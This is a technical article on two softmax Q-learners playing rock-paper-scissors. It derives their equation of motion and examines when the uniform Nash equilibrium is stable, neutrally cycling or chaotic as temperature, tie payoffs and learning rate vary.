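# Softmax reinforcement learning in rock-paper-scissors: when the Nash equilibrium loses stability and what follows

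## The game, the learners and what stability means

In rock-paper-scissors, two players each choose one of three actions at the same moment: rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Every action loses to one of the others, so a player who always does the same thing is easy to beat. At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, choosing more often the actions that have brought good rewards. Two such agents that play each other thousands of times may settle at the equilibrium. Their choices may also cycle regularly through the three actions, or follow a pattern that never repeats. The outcome depends on how randomly the agents choose, what a tie is worth, how fast they learn and how much weight they give to future rewards.

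### The game and its equilibrium

Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie ε. The rows below are a player's own actions, the columns the opponent's.

| | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | ε | 1 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | ε | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | −1 | ε |

*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) gives each player a table of this form with its own tie payoff, ε_X for player X and ε_Y for player Y. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss, exactly when ε_X + ε_Y = 0. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) gives an example in which a tie is worth more to one side. Two broadcasters compete for one time slot, and the audience prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports. If both show sports and one makes better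 sports programmes, the tie favours that company. The paper keeps ε between −1 and 1 because ties dominate the game outside that range. With ε above 1, for instance, a tie is worth more than a win, so two players who both play rock have no reason to stop.

A mixed strategy is a list of three probabilities, one per action. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If Y plays rock, scissors and paper with probabilities y₁, y₂ and y₃, X's expected payoffs are:

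- rock: εy₁ + y₂ − y₃
- scissors: −y₁ + εy₂ + y₃
- paper: y₁ − y₂ + εy₃

When all three probabilities are 1/3, every line equals ε/3, so X cannot gain by switching. The same holds for Y, so the equal mix, or centre, is an equilibrium.

It is also the only one when ε lies strictly between −1 and 1. Suppose Y never played paper in some equilibrium. Rock would then give X a higher payoff than scissors, by (1+ε)y₁ + (1−ε)y₂, so X would never play scissors. By the same argument, paper would then give Y a higher payoff than rock, so Y would never play rock either. Y would therefore play only scissors, and X would respond by playing only rock. But Y's best reply to rock is paper, which contradicts the assumption. By symmetry, the other cases also lead to contradictions, so both players must use all three actions.

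X will mix all three moves only if they have the same expected payoff, and since the three payoffs add up to ε, each must be ε/3. Let y₁ = 1/3 + d₁ and y₂ = 1/3 + d₂. The conditions on rock and scissors become (1+ε)d₁ + 2d₂ = 0 and 2d₁ + (1−ε)d₂ = 0. The determinant of this pair of equations is −(3 + ε²), which is never zero, so d₁ = d₂ = 0 and Y must be at the centre. The same argument with the players exchanged puts X at the centre too.

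None of this determines whether learners reach the equilibrium. The usual test for an equilibrium, described in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), is to hold the other players' strategies fixed, compute a best reply, and check whether it earns more. But when the other players are also learning, their strategies change. Also, if Y plays the equal mix exactly, every strategy X could use earns ε/3, so X loses nothing by moving away from the centre and has no incentive to return.

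The difficulty is general, since Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no learning process can converge robustly to every Nash equilibrium if the players adjust without regard to one another's payoffs. So and Ma (2025) start from this result in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* and note that, for standard learning dynamics, the equilibria with fully robust convergence are the strict ones, in which each player has a single best action. The equilibrium at the centre of rock-paper-scissors is far from strict, because all three actions do equally well there.

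### Learners that see only their own rewards

The learners here are independent learners, as Claus and Boutilier (1998) named them in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. An independent learner chooses an action, receives a reward and updates its estimate of that action's value, without recording the opponent's actions. A joint-action learner keeps a value for every pair of actions and a model of the opponent's behavior. In the simple coordination game that Claus and Boutilier tested, this extra information helped only a little.

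After each round, the learner changes its estimate Q for the chosen action to Q + η(r − Q), where r is the reward and the learning rate η is the share of the gap between Q and r that one update closes. For example, if the estimate for rock is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, a loss (r = −1) lowers the estimate to 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.2) = 0.08. The update is the same whether rock is a poor choice or the opponent happened to show paper. As Albrecht and colleagues point out, a win with rock against scissors and a loss with rock against paper can average out to a value of zero for rock, although both results depended entirely on the opponent's choice.

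This would be harmless for a learner facing a fixed opponent, since its estimates would converge to the true average payoffs. Against another learner, the averages themselves change. Claus and Boutilier warned that the environment is then nonstationary and that the usual convergence guarantee no longer holds. The set-up remains common. For example, *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) uses independent learners, with no knowledge of their opponents, to check predictions derived from an idealised model.

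The estimates still have to become choices. The softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, selects action i with probability

xᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / [exp(Q₁/T) + exp(Q₂/T) + exp(Q₃/T)],

where T, the temperature, sets how randomly the agent chooses. Suppose that ties pay nothing and that the opponent overplays scissors, choosing it 7 times in 15 and the other two actions 4 times each. Rock then pays 0.2 on average, scissors 0 and paper −0.2. A learner with accurate estimates chooses as follows.

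| Action | Estimate | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.2 | 0.402 | 0.867 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0.329 | 0.117 |
| Paper | −0.2 | 0.269 | 0.016 |

At the higher temperature, the learner's estimates barely affect its choices. At the lower one, it plays rock almost nine times in ten, which works well against the current opponent, but an opponent that is also learning could exploit it. Only the differences between estimates matter, because a constant added to all three cancels out of the fraction. As T grows, the choice probabilities approach the equal mix, and as T falls to zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Sato and his co-authors write the rule with a sensitivity β and a memory-loss rate α, and the ratio α/β takes the place of T.

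*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) cites experiments in which monkeys playing a competitive game made choices consistent with softmax.

In most games, a positive temperature moves the point where learning comes to rest away from the Nash equilibrium, but in rock-paper-scissors it does not. At the centre, all three actions have the same expected payoff, ε/3, so the learner's estimates are equal and softmax gives the actions equal probabilities at any temperature. The centre is therefore a rest point, so learners that are exactly there stay there. It is also a quantal response equilibrium, meaning that each player's softmax choice is consistent with the payoffs that the other's choices produce. Changing T can still affect learners near the centre.

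### The triangle of strategies

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, two of them determine the third, and every mixed strategy is a point in a triangle. The corners are the pure strategies. The closer a point lies to a corner, the more often the player uses the action at that corner.

```
            Rock
              .
             / \
            /B  \
           /     \
          /       \
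         /         \
        /           \
       /     A       \
      /       C       \
     /                 \
    /                   \
   /                     \
  /_______________________\
Scissors               Paper
```

C is the centre, A is the softmax choice at T = 1 from the table above, and B is the choice at T = 0.1. Lowering the temperature with the estimates unchanged moves the point from near the centre almost to the rock corner.

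Each player's strategy is a point in its own triangle, so the state of a match has four dimensions. Albrecht and colleagues draw one match, between agents whose learning algorithm varies its step size, as two paths that both finish at the centre. One triangle shows only part of the state, so X's path can cross itself if Y's strategy was different each time X reached the crossing point.

Self-play, in the narrow sense of one strategy playing against itself, keeps the two players' probabilities equal and reduces the state to two dimensions. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer associate this case with a population from which two statistically identical players are repeatedly drawn, whereas an actual match has two fixed players who learn separately. In continuous time, a smooth trajectory in two dimensions cannot cross itself, which rules out chaos, but chaos is possible in the four dimensions of two separate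 learners. An instability can also go unnoticed in self-play, because self-play excludes any disturbance that moves the two players' strategies in different directions.

### What happens to a small disturbance

Both players start at the centre, and X then shifts slightly, playing rock with probability 0.34 and the other two actions with probability 0.33 each. If ties pay nothing, paper now earns Y 0.01 per round, rock 0 and scissors −0.01. As Y's estimates adjust to these payoffs, Y plays paper more often. Scissors then becomes profitable for X, and as X plays it more, rock becomes profitable for Y. The state therefore circles the centre, and stability depends on how the size of the circle changes.

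If the circle shrinks until the nudge has vanished, the centre is asymptotically stable, or stable for short. If the circle keeps its size, the centre is neutrally stable, so learners that start close to it stay close but never reach it. If the circle grows, the centre is unstable, and learners that start anywhere except exactly on the equilibrium move away from it. Kianercy and Galstyan observe that some Nash equilibria are unstable rest points, which learning cannot reach.

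Close to a rest point the motion is nearly linear, and each eigenvalue describes one way in which a disturbance can develop. Its real part is the growth rate and its imaginary part is the speed of rotation. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) gives the eigenvalues at the centre for a single evolving population, the counterpart of self-play without any softmax randomness. With payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and ε for a tie, and a selection strength of 1, the eigenvalues are ε/3 ± 0.577i. One revolution takes 2π/0.577, or about 10.9 units of time. In each revolution the disturbance grows by 44 per cent for ε = 0.1, shrinks by 30 per cent for ε = −0.1 and keeps its size for ε = 0. A positive tie payoff makes disturbances grow because ties between rocks are a little more common in a population that plays slightly too much rock, so the payoff rewards the excess.

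Two players who learn separately face a further obstacle. So and Ma explain that the eigenvalues of the usual learning dynamics at a mixed equilibrium add up to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts. If one disturbance shrinks, another must grow, so the equilibrium can be neutrally stable at best. Softmax choice at a positive temperature removes this constraint. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield describe learning as two opposing processes: adaptation, which concentrates choices on whatever currently pays best, and memory loss, which flattens them again and so damps every disturbance.

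Kianercy and Galstyan showed that when each player has only two actions, two softmax learners converge at every positive temperature. They suspect that an earlier report of limit cycles mistook slow convergence for cycling. Randomness in the learners' choices makes any region of states shrink over time. In two dimensions this rules out a closed orbit, because the area inside one would have to stay constant. Three actions each give four dimensions, where a region can lose volume while stretching in one direction, so the guarantee no longer applies.

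Learners that leave an unstable centre may approach a limit cycle, an isolated closed orbit that attracts nearby trajectories when it is stable. By contrast, the orbits around a neutrally stable centre lie packed side by side, and a learner stays on the one it started on. Learners may also move chaotically. Chaotic motion stays within bounds but never repeats, and trajectories from two almost identical starting points separate at an exponential rate. The average rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent, which extends the idea of a growth rate from a single rest point to a whole trajectory. A positive exponent on a bounded orbit signals chaos.

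Rewards are a poor guide to which of these is happening. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) simulated a single population with ε = 0, starting from probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The state kept circling the centre while the average payoff stayed at exactly zero, so anyone monitoring only the payoff would have concluded that learning had finished.

Small changes to the game can switch the learners from one kind of motion to another. Sato and Crutchfield simulated two learners with slight memory loss, holding X's tie payoff at 0.5 and varying Y's, ε_Y. They found a limit cycle at ε_Y = 0.025 and a chaotic attractor at ε_Y = −0.365. In games close enough to zero-sum, the learners could reach the equilibrium. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) points to similar causes in a much larger game modelled on disordered magnets. It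 identifies the degree of competition and the speed of memory loss as the main determinants of whether learning is stable. It compares the search for such quantities to engineers' use of the Reynolds number to predict whether a flow will be smooth or turbulent.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to replace the analogy with a calculation. The calculation involves the temperature, the two tie payoffs, and two further parameters that belong to the algorithm, the learning rate and the discount factor γ. Q-learning, the method behind the update above, uses γ to weight its estimate of future value. The question is which values of these parameters make the learners settle, which make them cycle, and which make their play irregular.

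## From the learning rule to an equation of motion

A match between two softmax learners is a random process, because each update depends on what both players happened to choose. Stability is easier to study in a deterministic equation for the choice probabilities. Sato and Crutchfield derived such an equation in 2002. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts derived the same equation from Q-learning, with different symbols, in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (2003).

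### The derivation

The agents in Sato and Crutchfield's model add each reward to a memory, which decays at rate α:

Qᵢ(n+1) = Qᵢ(n) + Rᵢ − αQᵢ(n).

The players choose action i with probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ). Their memory rule differs from the update Q + η(r − Q) only in its units. Multiplying the memory rule by α and writing Vᵢ for αQᵢ gives Vᵢ(n+1) = Vᵢ(n) + α(Rᵢ − Vᵢ(n)), which is the earlier update with a learning rate of α. The exponent βQᵢ equals Vᵢ divided by α/β, so the choice rule is softmax at temperature T = α/β. For example, if rock always earns 0.2, with α = 0.1 and β = 1, the memory for rock grows to Q = 2, where decay balances the reward. The exponent is then 2, the same as for an estimate of 0.2 at a temperature of 0.1.

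Getting from this rule to an equation of motion takes three assumptions.

Suppose both agents keep their probabilities fixed for many rounds before they update. If they choose independently of each other, X's average reward for action i approaches its expected payoff (Ay)ᵢ, where A is X's payoff table and y is Y's list of probabilities. For rock this is εy₁ + y₂ − y₃. Keeping the probabilities fixed for long enough is a strong assumption because the average converges slowly. At the centre, when ties give zero reward, the reward from a single play of rock has a standard deviation of 0.82. An agent therefore needs about 6,700 plays of rock, or about 20,000 rounds, to estimate rock's average payoff with a standard error of 0.01.

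**Small steps.** If each update changes the probabilities only slightly, a derivative can replace the difference between one update and the next:

dQᵢ/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − αQᵢ.

Whether a step is small depends on η/T, not on η alone. With a learning rate η = 0.1 and a temperature T = 0.1, one win with rock raises its estimated value from 0 to 0.1, which multiplies the odds of choosing rock over each other action by 2.7.

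The equation for dQᵢ/dt assumes that the values of all three actions update at the same rate, however often the agent plays each one. In the discrete rule of Sato and colleagues, only the chosen action earns a reward. Their appendix averages over the rounds in which X plays action i, so the equation doesn't depend on how frequent those rounds are. For an agent that sees only its own rewards, this is the least realistic of the three assumptions.

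The rest is calculus. The softmax rule gives log xᵢ = βQᵢ − log Z, where Z is the sum of the three exponentials. Differentiating, and using the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1, gives

d(log xᵢ)/dt = β[dQᵢ/dt − Σₖ xₖ dQₖ/dt].

Now substitute the equation for dQᵢ/dt. The payoffs contribute β[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay], where x·Ay is X's average payoff. The decay contributes −αβ[Qᵢ − Σₖ xₖQₖ]. Since βQᵢ = log xᵢ + log Z, and log Z is the same for every action, the memories can be eliminated altogether:

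**d(log xᵢ)/dt = β[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] + α[−log xᵢ − H],**

where H = −Σₖ xₖ log xₖ is the average of −log x, also known as the entropy of the strategy. The equation for Y has the same form, with Y's payoff table B.

### Selection and forgetting

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of an action's probability. The β term represents selection, which makes an action more common when it earns more than the player's average. The α term represents forgetting, which makes rare actions more common and common actions rarer, whatever they earn, because −log xᵢ is larger for rarer actions. This term is zero at the equal mix.

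Dividing the equation by β amounts to measuring time in units of 1/β. The payoff term then has weight 1 and the forgetting term has weight α/β. This ratio, the temperature, is the weight of forgetting relative to selection. For example, against the earlier opponent who overplays scissors, rock, scissors and paper earn 0.2, 0 and −0.2. If X currently plays them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, X's average payoff is 0.06 and the growth rates are as follows.

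| Action | Payoff minus average | −log x minus its average | Growth rate at T = 1 | Growth rate at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.14 | −0.337 | −0.197 | 0.106 |
| Scissors | −0.06 | 0.174 | 0.114 | −0.043 |
| Paper | −0.26 | 0.580 | 0.320 | −0.202 |

Rock is the best action in both cases. The learner plays it increasingly often at T = 0.1 but less often at T = 1, where it already plays rock more than a payoff advantage of 0.2 can sustain.

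### The equation in log-probabilities

The same dynamics take a simpler form when the state consists of log-probabilities. Let p be the list of X's three values of log xᵢ, shifted by a common constant so that they add up to zero, and let q be the same for Y. Softmax turns p back into X's probabilities. For two players with the same α and β, and with time in units of 1/β,

dp/dt = A·softmax(q) − T·p,
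dq/dt = B·softmax(p) − T·q.

Subtracting a third of the player's tie payoff from every entry of the payoff table keeps p and q centred on zero and does not affect behaviour. Temperature now appears only as a steady decay, and the softmax function is the only nonlinear part.

Several facts can be read off directly. If Y stops learning, X's payoffs become a fixed list r, and the equation has an exact solution:

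p(t) = r/T + [p(0) − r/T]·exp(−Tt).

X therefore converges from any starting point, and a disturbance dies away at rate T. Sato and colleagues simulated such a case with α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and the payoffs from facing an opponent who always plays rock, with a tie worth 0.5. The temperature is 3, so the formula gives final probabilities of about 0.36 for rock, 0.42 for paper and 0.22 for scissors. With α = 0, the same learner ended up playing only paper. A single softmax learner with a fixed opponent never cycles, so any cycling must come from the two learners responding to each other.

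The equation also limits how unequal the action probabilities can become. With ε between −1 and 1, one action can earn at most 2 more than another, so in the long run the difference between two entries of p cannot exceed 2/T. At T = 1, no action ends up more than 7.4 times as likely as another. At T = 0.1 the limit is about 485 million, which is hardly a constraint in practice, but learners who leave an unstable centre still cannot drift all the way to a pure strategy.

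The payoff term in dp/dt depends only on q, and the payoff term in dq/dt only on p, so neither changes the volume of a set of nearby states. The decay terms shrink that volume at a rate of T for each of the four dimensions, so after time t a fraction exp(−4Tt) remains. More generally, Sato and Crutchfield give a shrinkage rate of (N − 1)(α_X + α_Y), in the original time units, for two agents with N actions each.

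### The replicator equation at T = 0

When α = 0, the forgetting term vanishes and the equation becomes the replicator equation. In evolutionary biology, where this equation originated, x is the mix of types in a population, and a type spreads in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. In learning, x is one agent's strategy, and selection acts on actions.

Other learning rules lead to the same equation. In Cross learning, an agent keeps no value estimates and instead shifts probability directly towards the action it just played, by an amount proportional to the reward. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that this rule becomes the replicator equation as the steps shrink. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (2015), Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues simulated Cross learners in three two-action games with updates scaled down by a factor of 1,000, and the paths closely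 followed the replicator equation.

When T = 0 in this equation, α = 0 and β is finite, so the agent remembers the sum of all its past rewards and responds to that sum with moderate sensitivity, rather than always taking the action with the highest estimate. In the units of Q-learning, β = η/T, so if β stays fixed as T falls to zero, the learning rate η must also fall to zero. The replicator learner is thus the limit of an agent that averages over an ever longer past and reacts ever more sharply to small differences in the average.

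### Where ordinary Q-learning departs from the equation

In Tuyls and colleagues' Q-learning version, the payoff term has weight η/T and the forgetting term has weight η.

| | Sato and colleagues | Tuyls and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of selection | β | η/T |
| Weight of forgetting | α | η |
| Ratio of forgetting to selection | α/β | T |

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) removes the common factor η/T by rescaling time, which leaves T as the only parameter. Papers differ in where they put the temperature in the exponent. *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics* ('t Hoen and Tuyls, 2004) multiplies the estimates by its temperature, so a higher value makes choices less random.

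They also tested the equation against real Q-learners in a game where two agents do best by choosing different tasks. The equation implies that the equilibrium where both choose at random is unstable. From 25 starting points, every run of Q-learning ended with the agents on different tasks.

Such agreement is not guaranteed, however. Kaisers and Tuyls pointed out in 2010 that the derivation treats Q-learning as if it updated all its estimates in every round, when it updates only the estimate of the chosen action. Estimates for rarely played actions therefore change more slowly than the equation assumes. For example, a learner with a learning rate of 0.01 might play rock with probability 0.867 and paper with probability 0.016, as in the earlier example at T = 0.1. If these probabilities stayed fixed, its estimate for rock would close half the gap to rock's true average payoff in about 80 rounds,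 while its estimate for paper would take about 4,400 rounds to do the same.

Kaisers and Tuyls changed the algorithm to fit the equation. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning divides the learning rate for an action by the probability of playing it, so that infrequent updates are correspondingly larger. Taken literally, this can go badly wrong: with a learning rate of 0.1 and an action played 2 per cent of the time, one update would move the estimate by five times the gap. The practical version, which Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, set out, therefore uses a learning rate of η·min(c/xᵢ, 1), where c is a small constant. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the results are:

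| Probability of the action | Learning rate when played | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The agent updates its estimates at the same average speed for all actions with probability above 0.05, as the equation requires. Below 0.05 the correction is incomplete, so the learning rule matches the equation least closely near the edges of the triangle. Batch Q-learning, in which an agent updates its estimates from many rounds played under a fixed policy, is another way to meet this requirement.

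The assumption also explains why the equation contains no discount factor γ. In a game with a single situation that repeats, Q-learning adds γ times its highest estimate to the reward. If all three actions receive this addition at the same rate, their estimates rise equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If only the chosen action receives it, the additions arrive at different times and do not cancel. Goll and colleagues found that the ordinary, incremental algorithm has the same rest points as the equation, but their stability can differ. A stability threshold derived from the equation for rock-paper-scissors therefore applies to frequency-adjusted learners, but needs a separate check for ordinary Q-learners.

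### Rest points and quantal response equilibria

At a rest point dp/dt and dq/dt are both zero, so p = Ay/T and q = Bx/T. Applying softmax to both sides gives

x = softmax(Ay/T), y = softmax(Bx/T).

These are the conditions for a softmax (logit) quantal response equilibrium, a concept that *Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026) credits to McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), among others. Each player still uses actions that earn less than the best one, which never happens at a Nash equilibrium.

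A player at a quantal response equilibrium could gain at most T·log 3 per round by switching to a best reply, because the softmax choice maximises the average payoff plus T times the entropy, and the entropy of three actions lies between 0 and log 3. This bound is 0.11 at T = 0.1. At T = 1 it is 1.10, which is more than the value of a win, so the bound is of little use there.

### An equilibrium that moves and an equilibrium that loses stability

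Learners may fail to settle at a Nash equilibrium for two reasons. The equilibrium may no longer be a rest point, so that even learners who start exactly on it drift away, or it may still be a rest point but an unstable one.

The argument that makes the centre a rest point also applies to any Nash equilibrium in which both players use all three actions. Each player's actions earn the same payoff there, so softmax pulls their probabilities towards one third. The equilibrium is therefore a rest point only if all these probabilities are already one third.

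Rock-paper-scissors with equal win payoffs meets this condition even when the two players have different tie payoffs or temperatures. If a win with rock instead pays 2 and costs the loser 2, with all other payoffs unchanged and ties worth nothing, both players choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each at the Nash equilibrium. All three actions earn zero against this mix, so selection has no effect and only forgetting changes the probabilities. The probability of paper starts to fall at a relative rate of 0.35T, and the probabilities of rock and scissors start to rise at the same relative rate. The rest point therefore differs from the Nash equilibrium. At T = 1, it is near 0.37 for rock, 0.39 for paper and 0.24 for scissors.

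This happens at any positive temperature, whether small disturbances grow or shrink. If simulated learners settle on a steady mix away from the Nash equilibrium, that is a sign of a shifted rest point. Continued circling around the equilibrium is a sign that it has lost stability. Both can happen at once in a game with unequal payoffs.

*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) describes a trade-off between accuracy and stability in a related learning process in which accumulated scores also fade. Lowering the temperature brings the rest point closer to a Nash equilibrium, but below a certain temperature the paper's guarantee of local stability no longer holds. In the symmetric game, the rest point already coincides with the equilibrium, so lowering the temperature does not improve accuracy but still weakens the damping that keeps the learners there.

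## Learners that forget nothing: orbits that never settle

At T = 0 the forgetting term is gone, and both players follow the replicator equation:

d(log xᵢ)/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay,
d(log yᵢ)/dt = (Bx)ᵢ − y·Bx.

One unit of time corresponds to 1/β rounds, or 10 rounds if β = 0.1.

### What the zero-sum game conserves

The relative entropy from the centre to X's mix measures how far X is from equal play:

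D_X = −(log x₁ + log x₂ + log x₃)/3 − log 3.

D_X is zero at the centre and grows without limit as any of the three probabilities approaches zero. It has a value of 0.42 for a player who chooses rock, scissors and paper with probabilities 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6.

To find how D_X changes, average X's three equations. The average of (Ay)ᵢ over the three actions is ε_X/3, because each column of the payoff table adds up to ε_X. Therefore

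dD_X/dt = x·Ay − ε_X/3.

The right-hand side is X's current expected payoff minus its equilibrium payoff. X moves away from the centre when its expected payoff is above the equilibrium payoff and back towards the centre when it is below. The same holds for Y.

In a zero-sum game, whatever X earns above its equilibrium payoff, Y earns below its own. One player's distance from equilibrium grows exactly as fast as the other's shrinks, so the sum of the two distances, E = D_X + D_Y, never changes. Hofbauer noted this constant in 1996, and Sato and colleagues interpreted it as a shared distance from the equilibrium. If the players have different sensitivities, the sum is still constant once each distance is divided by that player's β.

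E is zero only when both players are at the centre, so a trajectory that starts anywhere else can never reach the equilibrium. It also can't reach the edge of either triangle, where E would be infinite. Suppose X starts with the mix above and Y with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then E = 0.42 + 0.32 = 0.74, and no probability can fall below about 0.016 or rise above about 0.86 during the match.

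This conservation law holds only in the limiting case. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* proves that in zero-sum games the same sum of distances, now measured from the quantal response equilibrium, shrinks whenever both temperatures are positive.

### Regular and chaotic orbits

If each player had only two actions, the state would have two dimensions, and fixing E would confine it to a closed curve. In rock-paper-scissors, fixing E leaves three dimensions free. If the game conserves a second quantity, the trajectory winds around a doughnut-shaped surface (a torus) in a regular orbit that combines two rotations and almost repeats itself. Otherwise, the trajectory can be chaotic. Neither kind of trajectory has an attractor to settle on, because the motion preserves volume at T = 0. Physicists call this volume-preserving chaos Hamiltonian, after the equations for frictionless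 systems such as planets in orbit.

Sato and colleagues (2002) simulated the zero-sum game with tie payoffs of ε for X and −ε for Y, using 25 starting points. Y always began with probabilities of 0.5 for rock and 0.25 each for paper and scissors. X began with 0.5 for rock, between 0.01 and 0.25 for paper, and the rest for scissors. They computed the trajectories with a symplectic integrator, which keeps errors in E from building up. An ordinary method could make an orbit appear to spiral inwards or outwards when it does neither. They then marked where each trajectory crossed a fixed slice of the state space, on which a regular orbit leaves closed curves and a chaotic one leaves scattered dots.

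At ε = 0 every orbit was regular. At ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.5 some of the tori broke up, and chaotic orbits appeared between the regular ones. The largest Lyapunov exponents for the five starting points nearest the edge were:

| X's initial probability of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0490 | 0.0616 |
| 0.02 | 0.0014 | 0.0353 | 0.0350 |
| 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.0166 | 0.0281 |
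| 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0121 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

For regular orbits the true exponent is zero, so the ε = 0 column shows the numerical error, about 0.001. The chaotic values are 10 to 60 times larger. With an exponent of 0.0616, the gap between two neighbouring trajectories doubles about every 11 units of time, which is roughly one revolution around the centre.

Chaos in this table is associated with starting points far from the equilibrium, but distance alone does not determine whether an orbit is chaotic. In a later study, Sato and colleagues fixed E at 0.744 and ε at 0.5 and varied X's initial probability of rock. The orbits starting at 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 were chaotic, with exponents of 0.036, 0.042 and 0.026, but the orbit starting at 0.07 was regular, with an exponent of 0.0005. Knowing the game and the exact value of E is therefore not enough to predict whether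 the motion will be chaotic.

The evidence for regular motion at ε = 0 is also numerical, though a second group reached the same conclusion. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports no chaos for two players in the classic game, but chaos when three players each play against the other two.

### Why the averages still match the equilibrium

Although the players never reach the equilibrium, their long-run averages do. For payoffs, this follows from the equation for D_X. X's total earnings above the equilibrium payoff equal the change in D_X, and D_X always lies between 0 and E. When E = 0.74, X's average payoff over 1,000 units of time is therefore within 0.001 of ε_X/3.

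A similar argument, which Sato and colleagues take from Schuster and co-authors (1981), covers the mixes. On any orbit log xᵢ stays within fixed limits, so its total change divided by the elapsed time tends to zero. Averaging the replicator equation over a long time then gives

(Aȳ)ᵢ = X's average payoff, for each action i,

where ȳ is Y's average mix. All three actions earn the same against ȳ, and the equal mix is the only one with that property, as the uniqueness argument for the equilibrium showed. Exchanging the players gives the same result for X.

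At any moment, play can be far from these averages. With the starting mixes above and ε_X = 0.5, X expects to earn 0.37 per round, compared with 0.17 at the equilibrium, and Y expects to lose 0.37. Later the advantage reverses. Sato and colleagues conclude that a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium to a chaotic orbit with the same average.

*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts this mild chaos with a more harmful kind. In the zero-sum game, the state keeps returning almost exactly to where it began, and the learners lose nothing on average. In the paper's population games, agents have closely aligned interests and learn in steps of fixed size, yet chaos leaves them worse off than at the equilibrium, even in the long run.

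### Can an opponent who forecasts exploit the learner?

Sato and colleagues argued from their simulations that if a learner's mix changes in a regular pattern, an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can predict it and profit. Regular motion would then be a sign that the learning rule is too simple to represent a human player. Chaotic motion is hard to extrapolate even for an intelligent opponent, so the learner has no obvious reason to change its rule. By this argument, capable players would keep missing the equilibrium only if the motion were chaotic.

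The equation for D_X can be used to test this argument, because its derivation assumes nothing about how Y plays. Even if Y always knows X's current mix, Y's total profit above the equilibrium payoff in the zero-sum game equals the fall in D_X divided by β. Since D_X cannot drop below zero, the profit can never exceed the starting value of D_X divided by β. For the mix with D_X = 0.42 and β = 0.1, the limit is 4.2 points, however many rounds they play. Y can profit only by driving X towards the centre, where no profit remains.

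In the model that Sato and colleagues studied, a learner loses at most a fixed sum to a forecaster, and this limit is the same whether the learner's motion would otherwise have been regular or chaotic.

The argument is stronger for learners that update in finite steps. For the discrete version of the rule, in which all three estimates change every round, the standard bound on an opponent's gain is the fixed sum plus β/2 per round, and β/2 is 0.05 when β = 0.1. But chaos this weak would give such a learner little protection. At the largest exponent in the table, a small forecasting error doubles only about every 110 rounds, and an opponent trying to win the next round does not need to forecast further ahead than that. Sato and colleagues estimated that extrapolation needs an enormous amount of data above about five dimensions, and this game has four.

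People can exploit simple patterns. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022), participants played rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. They learned to beat the exploitable ones, even when this meant dropping an action that had just won, and played almost at random against the unexploitable ones. A learner is harder to exploit than an opponent with a fixed weakness, because its weakness shrinks as the other player exploits it.

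Sato and colleagues also conjectured that when both players can extrapolate, sufficiently sophisticated learning algorithms will either converge to the Nash equilibrium or become chaotic. A small calculation favours convergence near the centre of the zero-sum game. Suppose each player responds to a forecast equal to the current payoffs plus h times their rate of change. With ε = 0 and no forecasts, a disturbance has the eigenvalue s = ±0.577i, so it rotates without growing or shrinking. With forecasts, the eigenvalue λ satisfies λ = s(1 + hλ), so λ = s/(1 − hs). Its real part is −(h/3)/(1 + h²/3), which is negative for every positive h. At h = 0.1 the disturbance shrinks by about 30 per cent per revolution.

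Later work on zero-sum games is consistent with this. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* lists several algorithms designed to converge where simpler ones cycle, including "optimistic" learners, which use a prediction of the next payoff.

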